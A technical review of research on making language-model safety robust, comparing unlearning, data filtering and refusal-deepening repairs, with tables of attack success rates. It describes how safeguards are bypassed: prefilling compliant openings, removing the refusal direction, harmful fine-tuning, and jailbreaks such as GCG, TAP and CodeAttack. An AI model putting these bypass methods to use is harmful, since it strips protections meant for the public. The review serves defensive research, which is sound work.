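Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, try to make unlearning remove knowledge instead of hiding it. They argue that ordinary unlearning takes a shortcut by strengthening weights that suppress the harmful answer, while leaving much of what produces it intact. Later training easily disturbs this suppression, and the answer returns.

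Their method, FDCU, estimates whether each weight $\theta_i$ supports or opposes a harmful answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$A_i = \theta_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

A positive value means that the weight supports the answer. Gradient ascent changes the weight by a small multiple of $-\partial \log p/\partial\theta_i$. If $A_i$ is positive, this change has the opposite sign to the weight and shrinks it towards zero. If $A_i$ is negative, the change has the same sign and makes the weight larger, which strengthens a suppressor. To favour the shrinking, FDCU multiplies each weight's update by two factors:

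$$\Delta\theta_i \propto \frac{1}{1+\alpha f_i}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\beta h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The number $f_i$ measures how much changing the weight affects the model's performance on benign text, so the first factor protects useful knowledge. The number $h_i$ is 1 if $A_i$ is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\beta = 20$, so the second factor reduces updates to potential suppressors to 1/21 of their normal size. This slows the suppressors' growth but does not prevent it, although the paper describes it as a strict prohibition.

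The researchers retrained the unlearned models on a random 20% of the hazardous texts to test whether the knowledge returned. The table shows WMDP scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CIR, an earlier method, removes general-purpose components from the unlearning update so that the update mainly affects the targeted material.

| Method | Biology, before retraining | After | Computer security, before retraining | After |
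|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% | 52.4% | 35.4% | 59.6% |
| ELM | 32.2% | 41.2% | 27.2% | 38.5% |
| CIR | 32.4% | 33.4% | 27.9% | 27.1% |
| FDCU | 31.9% | 32.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

FDCU's scores barely changed, and the results for Qwen-3-8B were similar. This is the best evidence so far that unlearning can survive some retraining, but the test was fairly gentle, using LoRA to adjust two kinds of attention matrix over three passes through the data. ELM's biology score rose by only 9 points in this test, compared with 43 points in the experiment by Rosati and colleagues, who used a closely related Llama model and trained on WMDP questions. FDCU might do much worse under that attack. The paper also omits the original models' WMDP scores, so it is unclear how far unlearning had lowered them.

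It's also uncertain how much the block on suppressors contributed. In the knowledge experiments, FDCU used CIR's training objective, and CIR alone did almost as well. The researchers tested FDCU without the block, but in a separate experiment on refusal with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where removing the block lowered the refusal rate after retraining from 88.6% to 81.2%.

In the refusal experiments, unlearning with CKU raised Llama-3's refusal rate under jailbreaks from 79.6% to 93.5%, but retraining brought it back down to 80.3%. With FDCU, retraining lowered the rate only from 93.9% to 91.7%. A stable refusal rate is welcome, but in the researchers' example of successful erasure, the retrained model declines because the request conflicts with its values and ethics. It could do that with all its harmful knowledge intact.

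### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues began with a list of terms from a collection of hazardous biology papers. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could keep harmless ones.

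The filtered models are a useful comparison for unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, a safeguard called circuit breaking. This model scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which made it seem safer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught the unfiltered model the missing answers, so circuit breaking had probably hidden them.

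Circuit breaking did have the advantage of reducing the models' ability to use hazardous information in a prompt, which filtering did not do. No combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a prompt containing the answer.

Filtering also comes too late for a bank or hospital that starts from a finished model. Removing knowledge the model already has would require retraining it from scratch, which only a large developer could afford. Even the developer can't easily substitute false information for the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberate errors about hazardous biology, and this often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

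### The cost to neighbouring knowledge

Any method that removes a topic has to separate harmful facts from the useful ones closely related to them, many of which are dual-use. CUT lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score only slightly, from 58.5% to 57.0%, and largely preserved college biology and computer science. But it greatly reduced scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material. Someone developing a vaccine or defending a network would notice this loss much more than the drop in the average.

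Part of the difficulty is choosing which text to protect. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computer-security texts to protect, but using them made CUT less effective, apparently because the model relearned some of what it was meant to forget. They protected general Wikipedia text instead, which gave the method little information about the boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology. They also decided not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage.

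Ataee and Triantafillou measured the damage more directly with perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. RMU raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity about ten-thousandfold on the targeted texts and about a hundredfold on harmless texts from the same fields, which the method should have left alone. Perplexity didn't change on general Wikipedia text, so a test limited to general text would have missed the damage.

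## Whether restored refusal reaches past the first few tokens

Removing harmful knowledge can damage the useful knowledge around it, so a hospital may prefer to keep the knowledge and make refusal harder to bypass. How hard refusal is to bypass depends partly on how much of the answer it protects. A model might reliably refuse when it writes its own first words but still give harmful help when someone else supplies them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this weakness shallow alignment and argued that it underlies several kinds of jailbreak.

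### Where safety training changes the answer

At each position $k$ in an answer, a language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability, based on the request $x$ and the tokens already written, $y_{<k}$. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities from a safety-trained chat model with those from its base model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

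The divergence is zero when the two models make the same predictions. Suppose there were only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. If the chat model gave the refusal token a probability of 90% and the base model gave it 10%, $D_k$ would be about 1.76.

The researchers used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, then compared how the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B predicted these answers token by token. In both families, the two versions' predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than afterwards. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the curvature-aware repair work, reports a similar decline in divergence for Llama-3.1-8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about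 0.5 later on.

Some of this decline would probably occur regardless of training. Once an answer has begun, the earlier text limits what can come next, so two competent models will tend to agree. The divergence alone therefore doesn't show that the rest of a harmful answer is unprotected.

A more telling experiment used base models, which have had no safety training. Qi and colleagues prefilled the models' answers with openings like "I cannot" or "I apologize", which began 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to HEx-PHI. With these openings, most of the base models' harmful responses disappeared.

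| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B, harmful responses | Gemma-7B, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models evidently learned in pretraining that an answer that begins with a refusal continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers. Guo and colleagues took the effect of a prefilled apology as a sign that their damaged models kept some safety knowledge, but the base version of Llama-2 also shows a steep drop, and it has no such knowledge.

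The probability of a complete harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

In the extreme case, training could reduce the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model would then never begin the answer on its own, but would always finish it if given the first token.

To test how close real chat models come to this extreme, the researchers prefilled them with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answers and had GPT-4 judge what followed. The rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as $k$ increased. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so most of the rise came from the first five tokens. But even with 40 tokens of harmful text, about four in ten answers were not harmful, so safety training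 must have had some effect beyond the opening.

Fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens most. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for those tokens shifted furthest, and its ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. They then repeated the training with a modified loss that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and left later tokens almost unconstrained. The final ASR was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constrained model had trained on the same harmful answers, so its refusals would now mask anything it learned from them.

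### Why training concentrates on the opening

Bach and colleagues claim that shallow alignment arises "inevitably" when a model learns to predict one token after another. Language models normally train on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the gradient of each term determines how strongly that token's prediction changes the weights $\theta$. The size of the gradient from position $t$ is

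$$\mathrm{GradMag}(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\rVert_2$$

They give two reasons why it should shrink as the answer goes on. Later predictions depend on a longer context, which they say dilutes the signal. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the model's computations at early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

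Neither reason is convincing. A transformer passes every prediction through the same number of layers, wherever it falls in the text. The gradient that a later loss term sends back to earlier positions counts towards the later term, so it should, if anything, make $\mathrm{GradMag}(t)$ larger for late tokens. Pretraining also uses this loss, and models learn from it to predict the later parts of long documents well.

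Bach and colleagues support their account mainly with KL divergences and counts of "base-favoured" tokens, rather than with gradient measurements. They treat base-favoured tokens, which have a higher probability under the base model than under the chat model, as signs of incomplete safety learning. But each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if some tokens are more probable under the chat model, others must be more probable under the base model. Even a model with perfect safety training would therefore have base-favoured tokens. The counts were also higher at the start of harmful answers (about 45) than later (about 35), although safety training had changed the model most at the start. The comparison used the base model of Llama 3.1 and the chat model of Llama 3, which adds differences unrelated to safety training.

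A formula in Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests a simpler explanation. For a target token $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

$$g = W(p - e_r)$$

Here $p$ lists the model's predicted probabilities, $e_r$ has a 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere, and $W$ holds one vector per vocabulary token. Labunets applies this to the first token of a refusal, but the same calculation works at any position. If the model already gives the target a probability near 1, then $p - e_r$ is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from that token. The gradient therefore depends on how unexpected the token is, and only indirectly on its position.

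A base model given a harmful request assigns low probability to "I cannot", so training on those words produces a large gradient. Once they are in the context, the rest of the refusal is largely predictable. In harmful fine-tuning, the chat model instead assigns low probability to a compliant opening. Qi and colleagues did measure gradients in that setting, and found that both the loss and the gradients were largest over the first few tokens.

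On this explanation, shallow alignment comes from the choice of training examples. People who write training answers do not naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model's own answers, has the same gap. A model that always refuses at the start never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it is never penalised for continuing one.

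If the training examples cause shallow refusal, different examples should produce deeper refusal under the same loss. They did when Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings. Bach and colleagues' proposed method, which is also further training, reduced the success rate of prefilling from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary refusal data is likely to produce shallow alignment, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that shallow alignment is inevitable.

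### Do repairs act in the middle of an answer?

The repairs that need the least training are likely to restore refusal only in the first few tokens. The one-example repair teaches a model to answer a question with a two-sentence refusal. The example doesn't include a harmful answer already under way, and most of the learning should come from the first words of the refusal because they are the least expected.

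Repairs that edit weights or steer activations can push the model towards refusal at the fiftieth token of an answer as well as the first. ROSI and SPECTRA change matrices that process every token, and constant steering adds its vector at every position.

But it is uncertain whether the push helps there. Researchers usually compute the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and a direction that works at that point may be less relevant halfway through a list of instructions. The later layers must also turn the push into a refusal, and a model that learned to refuse only at the start of an answer may not be able to stop mid-sentence.

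SPECTRA's push also needs to be stronger on harmful text than on harmless text. Chhabra and colleagues found a strong difference between the two at the last token of the medical Llama-2's prompts, but it almost disappeared at an earlier token. If the difference can vary this much within the prompt, there is little reason to assume it holds throughout the answer. SPECTRA computes its subspace $\Pi$ from answer tokens, which may help, but its refusal direction $r$ comes from the prompt.

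The closest evidence on what happens during an answer comes from Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 answer tokens of undamaged chat models, then computed one direction from the difference between harmful and harmless answers and another from the difference between refusals and harmful answers. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, both directions aligned with the corresponding directions from the prompt. This is encouraging for repairs because it suggests that a refusal direction measured at the end of the prompt keeps much of its meaning as the answer begins.

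Chua and colleagues also studied PAIR, an automated jailbreak that rewrites a harmful request until the model complies. The rewritten prompts did not activate the harmfulness direction, but the answers did. They conclude that the model recognizes harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the request. The finding is suggestive, but the answer-side direction came from comparing harmful and harmless text, so new harmful text would probably score highly on it even if the score reflected only the subject matter. They also measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signal look stronger than it would at a typical token.

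A fine-tuned and repaired model may behave differently, so researchers need to measure the repair itself. This would be fairly simple for SPECTRA, because the size of the push at any token is $\alpha\, r^{\top}\Pi h$. Researchers could calculate it at every position in harmful answers, such as how to poison someone, and in harmless answers on similar subjects, such as how to treat poisoning. If the push were clearly larger in the harmful answers at the twentieth or hundredth token, the repair would be acting selectively there.

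### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen refusal by supplying the missing kind of example. Each of their 256 safety examples combined a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$ (here a piece of text, not a direction). Training minimised

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100, so the model had to break off a harmful answer and refuse. The researchers mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's own answers, to keep its other behaviour stable.

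This reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 prefilled tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The KL divergence from the base model also rose over the later tokens of harmful answers, which shows that the training affected more than the first few tokens. It also helped against attacks that do not use prefilling. The success rate of GCG's optimised strings on AdvBench requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Quality on ordinary instructions fell only slightly, from a 51.8% win rate against a reference model to 49.5%.

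In September 2025, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, proposed a method called DeepRefusal, which adds a second kind of pressure. While the model trains on refusals, the method keeps removing the refusal direction from its activations. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction scaled to length one, the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$ becomes

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\; \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top} h_t^{(l)}$$

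where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At the recommended setting of $p = 0.5$, the direction disappears from about a quarter of the layer and token combinations at random. The model must learn to refuse without relying on it at any particular place. Training also includes harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens, in the manner of Qi and colleagues.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CodeAttack disguises a harmful request as a programming task.

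| Version | Prefilling | Removing the refusal direction | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.8% | 92.5% | 87.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal without harmful openings | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% |

Ordinary refusal training hardly affected the success of prefilling attacks, as the shallow-alignment argument predicts. More surprisingly, the model in the last row, trained without harmful openings, kept refusing when the researchers removed its refusal direction but still continued most prefilled answers. Resistance to one attack evidently does not guarantee resistance to the other, so a repair needs to be tested against both.

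DeepRefusal's effectiveness varied by model and attack. Removing the refusal direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time against Llama-2, and CodeAttack succeeded 73.5% of the time against Mistral-7B, down from 86.5%. After DeepRefusal training, Llama-3 refused 28.5% of a set of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, compared with 39.5% after ordinary refusal training. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, but its MMLU score barely changed, from 63.82 to 63.61.

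### Linking refusal to recognized harm

HARC, which Chua and colleagues proposed in July 2026, tries to use the harm signal they found during the answer. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the method minimises

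$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

which pushes both similarities up to a target $m$. For a harmless request it pushes both down to zero or below. A matching loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 answer tokens. Other terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless text close to the original's.

The formula for this "coupling" adds two separate terms, so it trains the model to raise both signals on harmful requests but doesn't directly make refusal depend on recognition. Training did bring the two directions closer together in the layers it targeted.

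They compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same safety data. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Version | Average ASR over four jailbreaks | CodeAttack alone | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
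| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

The drop in false refusals is probably HARC's most useful result for a hospital, because its doctors ask many questions that sound dangerous. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-70B, where three of the four jailbreaks succeeded less than 1% of the time and CodeAttack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

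It is less clear that HARC makes refusal last past the first few tokens. The main tests used jailbreaks that work through the wording of the prompt, not prefilling. Versions trained only on prompt positions or only on answer positions reduced jailbreaks about as much as the full method, though the full method produced fewer false refusals. These experiments don't show that training on answer positions stops harmful answers already in progress.

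CodeAttack remained the hardest attack for HARC. Chua and colleagues argue that the loss can amplify only a signal that is already there, but the gradient of $p = \cos(h, v)$ with respect to $h$ has length $\sqrt{1-p^2}/\lVert h \rVert$, which is greatest when the signal is absent and $p$ is zero. A likelier reason is that the harmful training requests were not disguised as code, so the model never learned to treat requests disguised that way as harmful. Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when computing the directions, which would help under either explanation.

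### Varying how refusals begin

Labunets studied a different weakness, which is that refusals tend to start with the same few words. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", the term $-e_r$ in the gradient formula is the same for every example, and training pushes all the activations in roughly the same direction. That could be why removing a single direction is so effective.

Stable rank expresses how many directions a set of vectors really uses. For a matrix $M$ it is the sum of the squared entries divided by the square of the largest singular value. Applied to the first tokens of the training refusals, it reduces to

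$$\mathrm{sr}(E_r) = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $E_r$ has one row $e_r$ per example and $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. If all refusals begin alike, the stable rank is 1. With eight equally common openings it is 8.

In August 2026, Labunets tested the effect of varying how refusals begin by fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry requests. The training refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and Labunets compared checkpoints that had just reached a refusal rate of at least 60%. With more varied openings, the model's refusal-related activations had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction from the activations eliminated fewer refusals.

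Varied refusals differ only at the start of the answer, so there is no reason to expect them to help once someone has prefilled the first twenty tokens. The experiment also used a 1-billion-parameter model and an attack that removed only one direction, but an attacker could try removing several. Labunets does not expect varied refusals to be a complete defence by themselves.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) also looked at how widely refusal is spread across a network, by tracing which parts produce it after different kinds of training. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head had the largest effect after plain training on refusals. After training that included written reasoning about whether a request was safe, an MLP in the last layer had the largest effect. None of the training methods produced refusal that was at once spread over many components, harmless to general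 capability and easy to correct with small edits. Even refusal spread over many components could be shallow, operating only at the beginning of the answer.

### Deep refusal without removal

A model can resist prefilling with all its harmful knowledge intact. Suppose that at each token it switches to a refusal with probability $\rho$, and otherwise picks the next token exactly as it did before:

$$\pi'(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \rho\,\pi_{\text{refuse}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + (1-\rho)\,\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

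The chance that the model writes $n$ more tokens without switching to a refusal is $(1-\rho)^n$. With $\rho = 0.03$ and $n = 100$, this is about 5%, so prefilling would rarely yield a long harmful answer. But when the model did continue, it would write what it would have written anyway. This is still a refusal gate, but it can close at any token instead of only at the start.

Bach and colleagues came close to building such a gate. At each step in an answer, they compared next-token scores from the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured. With the first four tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while the MMLU score fell only from 68.0 to 66.8. The procedure changed no weights, so the model cannot have lost any knowledge.

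The training methods change the weights, so they could also weaken harmful capability, but their objectives reward refusal rather than worse performance on harmful tasks. After recovery training, Llama-2 was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although in several cases less so than before. About 160 harmful examples were enough to break HARC, which is probably too few to have taught the model much of what it needed to comply.

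If a prefilling test counts only harmful content, an unlearned model and a model with deep refusal would both score low. The unlearned model might continue from the harmful opening but produce nothing accurate or useful, whereas the model with deep refusal would break off and decline. Prefilling can expose refusal that covers only the first few tokens, but a model that withstands it may still be capable of giving harmful help.

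## How repaired models behave under prefilling and jailbreaks

A bank can check a repaired model by sending it plain harmful requests and counting the refusals, but an attacker will also try methods such as prefilling and jailbreaks. Researchers have rarely run the same attacks on the original, fine-tuned and repaired versions of a model, and when they have, the models mostly had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

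### One repair with and without prefilling

The fullest comparison comes from Bach and colleagues, who proposed the curvature-aware repair. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 instructions and answers written by people, and then repaired it. Their repair is a weight update, not steering. It uses no refusal direction and adds nothing to the activations. Instead, it changes the LoRA weights $\theta$ by

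$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

where $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the model's loss on 50 harmful examples. Moving along its gradient makes harmful text less probable. The matrix $H_{\text{retain}}$ describes how sharply the loss on benign text curves as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the change small where benign performance is sensitive and larger where it is not. The researchers approximate the inverse, because the exact one would be far too expensive to compute, and repeat the update three times.

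They then sent each version of the model 382 harmful requests from AdvBench, once as plain requests and once with the first four tokens of the answer fixed to a compliant opening. The last two columns of the table compare the damage from fine-tuning with how much of it the repair undid.

| Harmful responses | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Points lost | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
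| Plain requests | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 24.1 | 22.5 (93%) |
| Four tokens prefilled | 47.4% | 78.4% | 63.0% | 31.0 | 15.4 (50%) |

The repair undid nearly all the damage on plain requests but only half of it under prefilling. With 382 requests, the true share under prefilling could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% from sampling error alone, still well below 93%. The figures seem to come from a single fine-tuning run, so another run might give a different gap.

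Prefilling succeeded against the repaired model 63.0% of the time, but most of that weakness was already in the original model, where it succeeded 47.4% of the time. Even a perfect restoration would have left prefilling successful almost half the time, as one would expect if the original safety training was shallow. The other 15.6 points are damage from fine-tuning that the repair did not undo. The repair recovered only about half of the robustness lost to fine-tuning, although Bach and colleagues describe the repaired model as approaching the original's robustness.

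The 93% figure also makes the repaired model's result on plain requests look better than it is, because its 3.0% rate of harmful responses is still about twice the original model's. Prefilling multiplied the odds of a harmful response by about 63 in the original model and about 55 in the repaired one, so by this measure the repaired model's refusals were no shallower. Its rate was 1.6 points higher than the original's before prefilling and 15.6 points higher after. These odds multipliers are rough because the original model gave harmful responses to only about five plain requests.

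The repaired model gave harmful responses to 63% of prefilled requests, so it probably kept much of its harmful capability. It also kept its ordinary skills. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 72.4% after fine-tuning to 76.5% after repair.

Bach and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it is less convincing. They compared each model's loss on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning, and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 across six models, compared with at most 0.51 on general instructions. However, a correlation doesn't change if the loss on every example falls by the same amount, so it can stay high even if the model becomes more compliant overall. In Qwen2.5-7B, repair cut the rate of harmful responses from 24.7% to 1.5%, but the correlation with the original model only rose from 0.994 to 0.996,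 so it is a poor measure of whether a model refuses.

The researchers also tested how well Qwen's refusals survived random changes to its weights. The repaired model scored 56.1 and the fine-tuned one 21.1, where a higher score means the model stays safe under larger changes. This suggests that the repair did more than move the model just past the point of refusing. But an attacker with access to the weights would choose the changes deliberately, and there is no score for the original model for comparison.

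### Safe LoRA and SaLoRA

Bach and colleagues ran the same tests on two projection methods. Safe LoRA projects the fine-tuning update after training. *SaLoRA* (2025) acts during training by keeping the update out of the directions most active on harmful prompts, so it prevents damage rather than repairing it. The table gives each method's rate of harmful responses to plain requests.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
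|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.5% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0% | Not reported | 0.0% |
| SaLoRA | 8.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Curvature-aware repair | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

On Llama-3.1, Safe LoRA avoided 60% of the damage on plain requests, and SaLoRA avoided 72%. Under prefilling, each avoided less than half of the damage, and the attack succeeded against both more often than against the curvature-aware repair. All three methods scored a perfect 0% on Llama-2, but the researchers tested prefilling only on Llama-3.1, so the methods could still differ widely under that attack on Llama-2.

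The original *Safe LoRA* experiments make the method look much better. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 95.76%, and the projection reduced it to 3.03%, the original model's rate. After fine-tuning on the benign Alpaca data, the projection reduced the ASR from 86.67% to 6.67%. The "attack" in these experiments is the harmful training data, and the researchers tested the finished model with plain requests, so the figures don't show whether it resists jailbreaks.

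Safe LoRA did less well when other researchers tested it. The SaLoRA researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, and Safe LoRA lowered the rate of harmful responses from 31.7% to 14.5% in one of their two settings and from 23.7% to 15.7% in the other. Part of the difference may come from how many layers each team projected. In the experiment with 100 harmful examples, the Safe LoRA team projected every layer that LoRA had changed. SaLoRA also did better in its own researchers' tests, where 1.4% to 2.9% of Llama-3.1's responses were harmful. Bach and colleagues measured 8.1% for SaLoRA after fine-tuning on different data. Each team got its best results from its own method, so any single figure for these methods calls for some caution.

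*SaLoRA* also tests the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on harmful requests with added jailbreak strings, which the researchers optimised on two other models. The SaLoRA version behaved much like the original model. Safe LoRA did worse, as did InferAligner, a repair that adjusts activations while the model runs. But strings optimised on one model often work less well on another, so the test was easier to withstand than an attack optimised on the model itself.

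### SPECTRA under several attacks

Chhabra and colleagues gave SPECTRA a harder test by optimising GCG strings against the repaired models as well as the unrepaired ones. They also used adversarial decoding, which attacks how the software samples tokens, and GPTFuzz and TAP, which automatically search for wordings that get past refusal without access to the weights. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after repair.

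| Model | Plain requests | GCG | Adversarial decoding | GPTFuzz | TAP | Requests in the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 18.4% → 9.6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% | 28.78% → 11.56% |
| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 29.6% → 23.2% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% | 17% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 29% → 29% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% | 8.45% → 7.05% |
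| Gemma-2, medical | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.6% | 68.6% → 7% | 36% → 0% | 20% → 5.44% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 49.2% → 16% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% | 71.83% → 7.04% |

The Gemma-2 results are impressive, especially for the finance version, where the rate fell from 66% to 1%. The Llama-2 finance model started at a similar 62% but fell only to 47%, and it did not improve under adversarial decoding or GPTFuzz.

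All three Llama-2 models refused every plain request both before and after the repair, so testing with plain requests alone would have missed their vulnerability to optimised strings. Before the repair, these strings worked against two of the models more than 60% of the time. After the repair, their success rate ranged from 6% to 47%.

Repairs that protected against one attack did not always protect against another. SPECTRA stopped TAP completely in the law model, but GCG still succeeded 43% of the time. In the finance version of Gemma, TAP was the only attack whose success rate rose, from 8% to 10%. Every TAP figure is an even number, so the researchers may have used 50 requests, which would make the rise a single request.

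These results may be somewhat optimistic. Chhabra and colleagues tuned the repair strength separately for each model, and the tuning curves they show measure success against GCG, which is also one of the attacks in the final test. Without results for the original models, we can't calculate how much of the lost robustness SPECTRA recovered. Their paper contains no prefilling test, and they expect that sufficiently adaptive attacks could get around SPECTRA.

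### ROSI on models trained to ignore safety

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested jailbreaks on the Dolphin models after repairing them with ROSI directions measured under a safety system prompt. The table shows the rate of safe responses to 550 plain harmful requests, and the ASR for role-play jailbreaks and for WildJailbreak, a collection of misleadingly worded harmful requests.

| Dolphin model | Safe responses to plain requests | Role-play ASR | WildJailbreak ASR |
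|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 23.5% → 46.0% | 90.3% → 65.7% | 98.5% → 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 50.0% → 86.0% | 90.3% → 44.0% | 96.7% → 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 65.8% → 100.0% | 90.3% → 82.3% | 94.0% → 82.8% |
| Mistral, 24B | 64.4% → 92.0% | 80.7% → 64.3% | 87.5% → 63.2% |

Only the 8-billion-parameter model had a perfect score on plain requests, but it was also the most vulnerable to role-play jailbreaks. The 3-billion-parameter model still failed on 14% of plain requests but resisted those jailbreaks far better.

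The direction measured without the system prompt had made the 3-billion-parameter model comply with more of the plain requests, but it cut the role-play ASR from 90.3% to 52.7%. It also cut the ASR on another set of plain harmful requests, from 28.4% to 18.4%. The researchers used different judging models for the two plain sets, so the conflicting results may come from the requests or the judges. The "perfect" 8-billion-parameter model also failed on 14.3% of the second set. A score on one set of plain requests can therefore be a poor guide to results on another.

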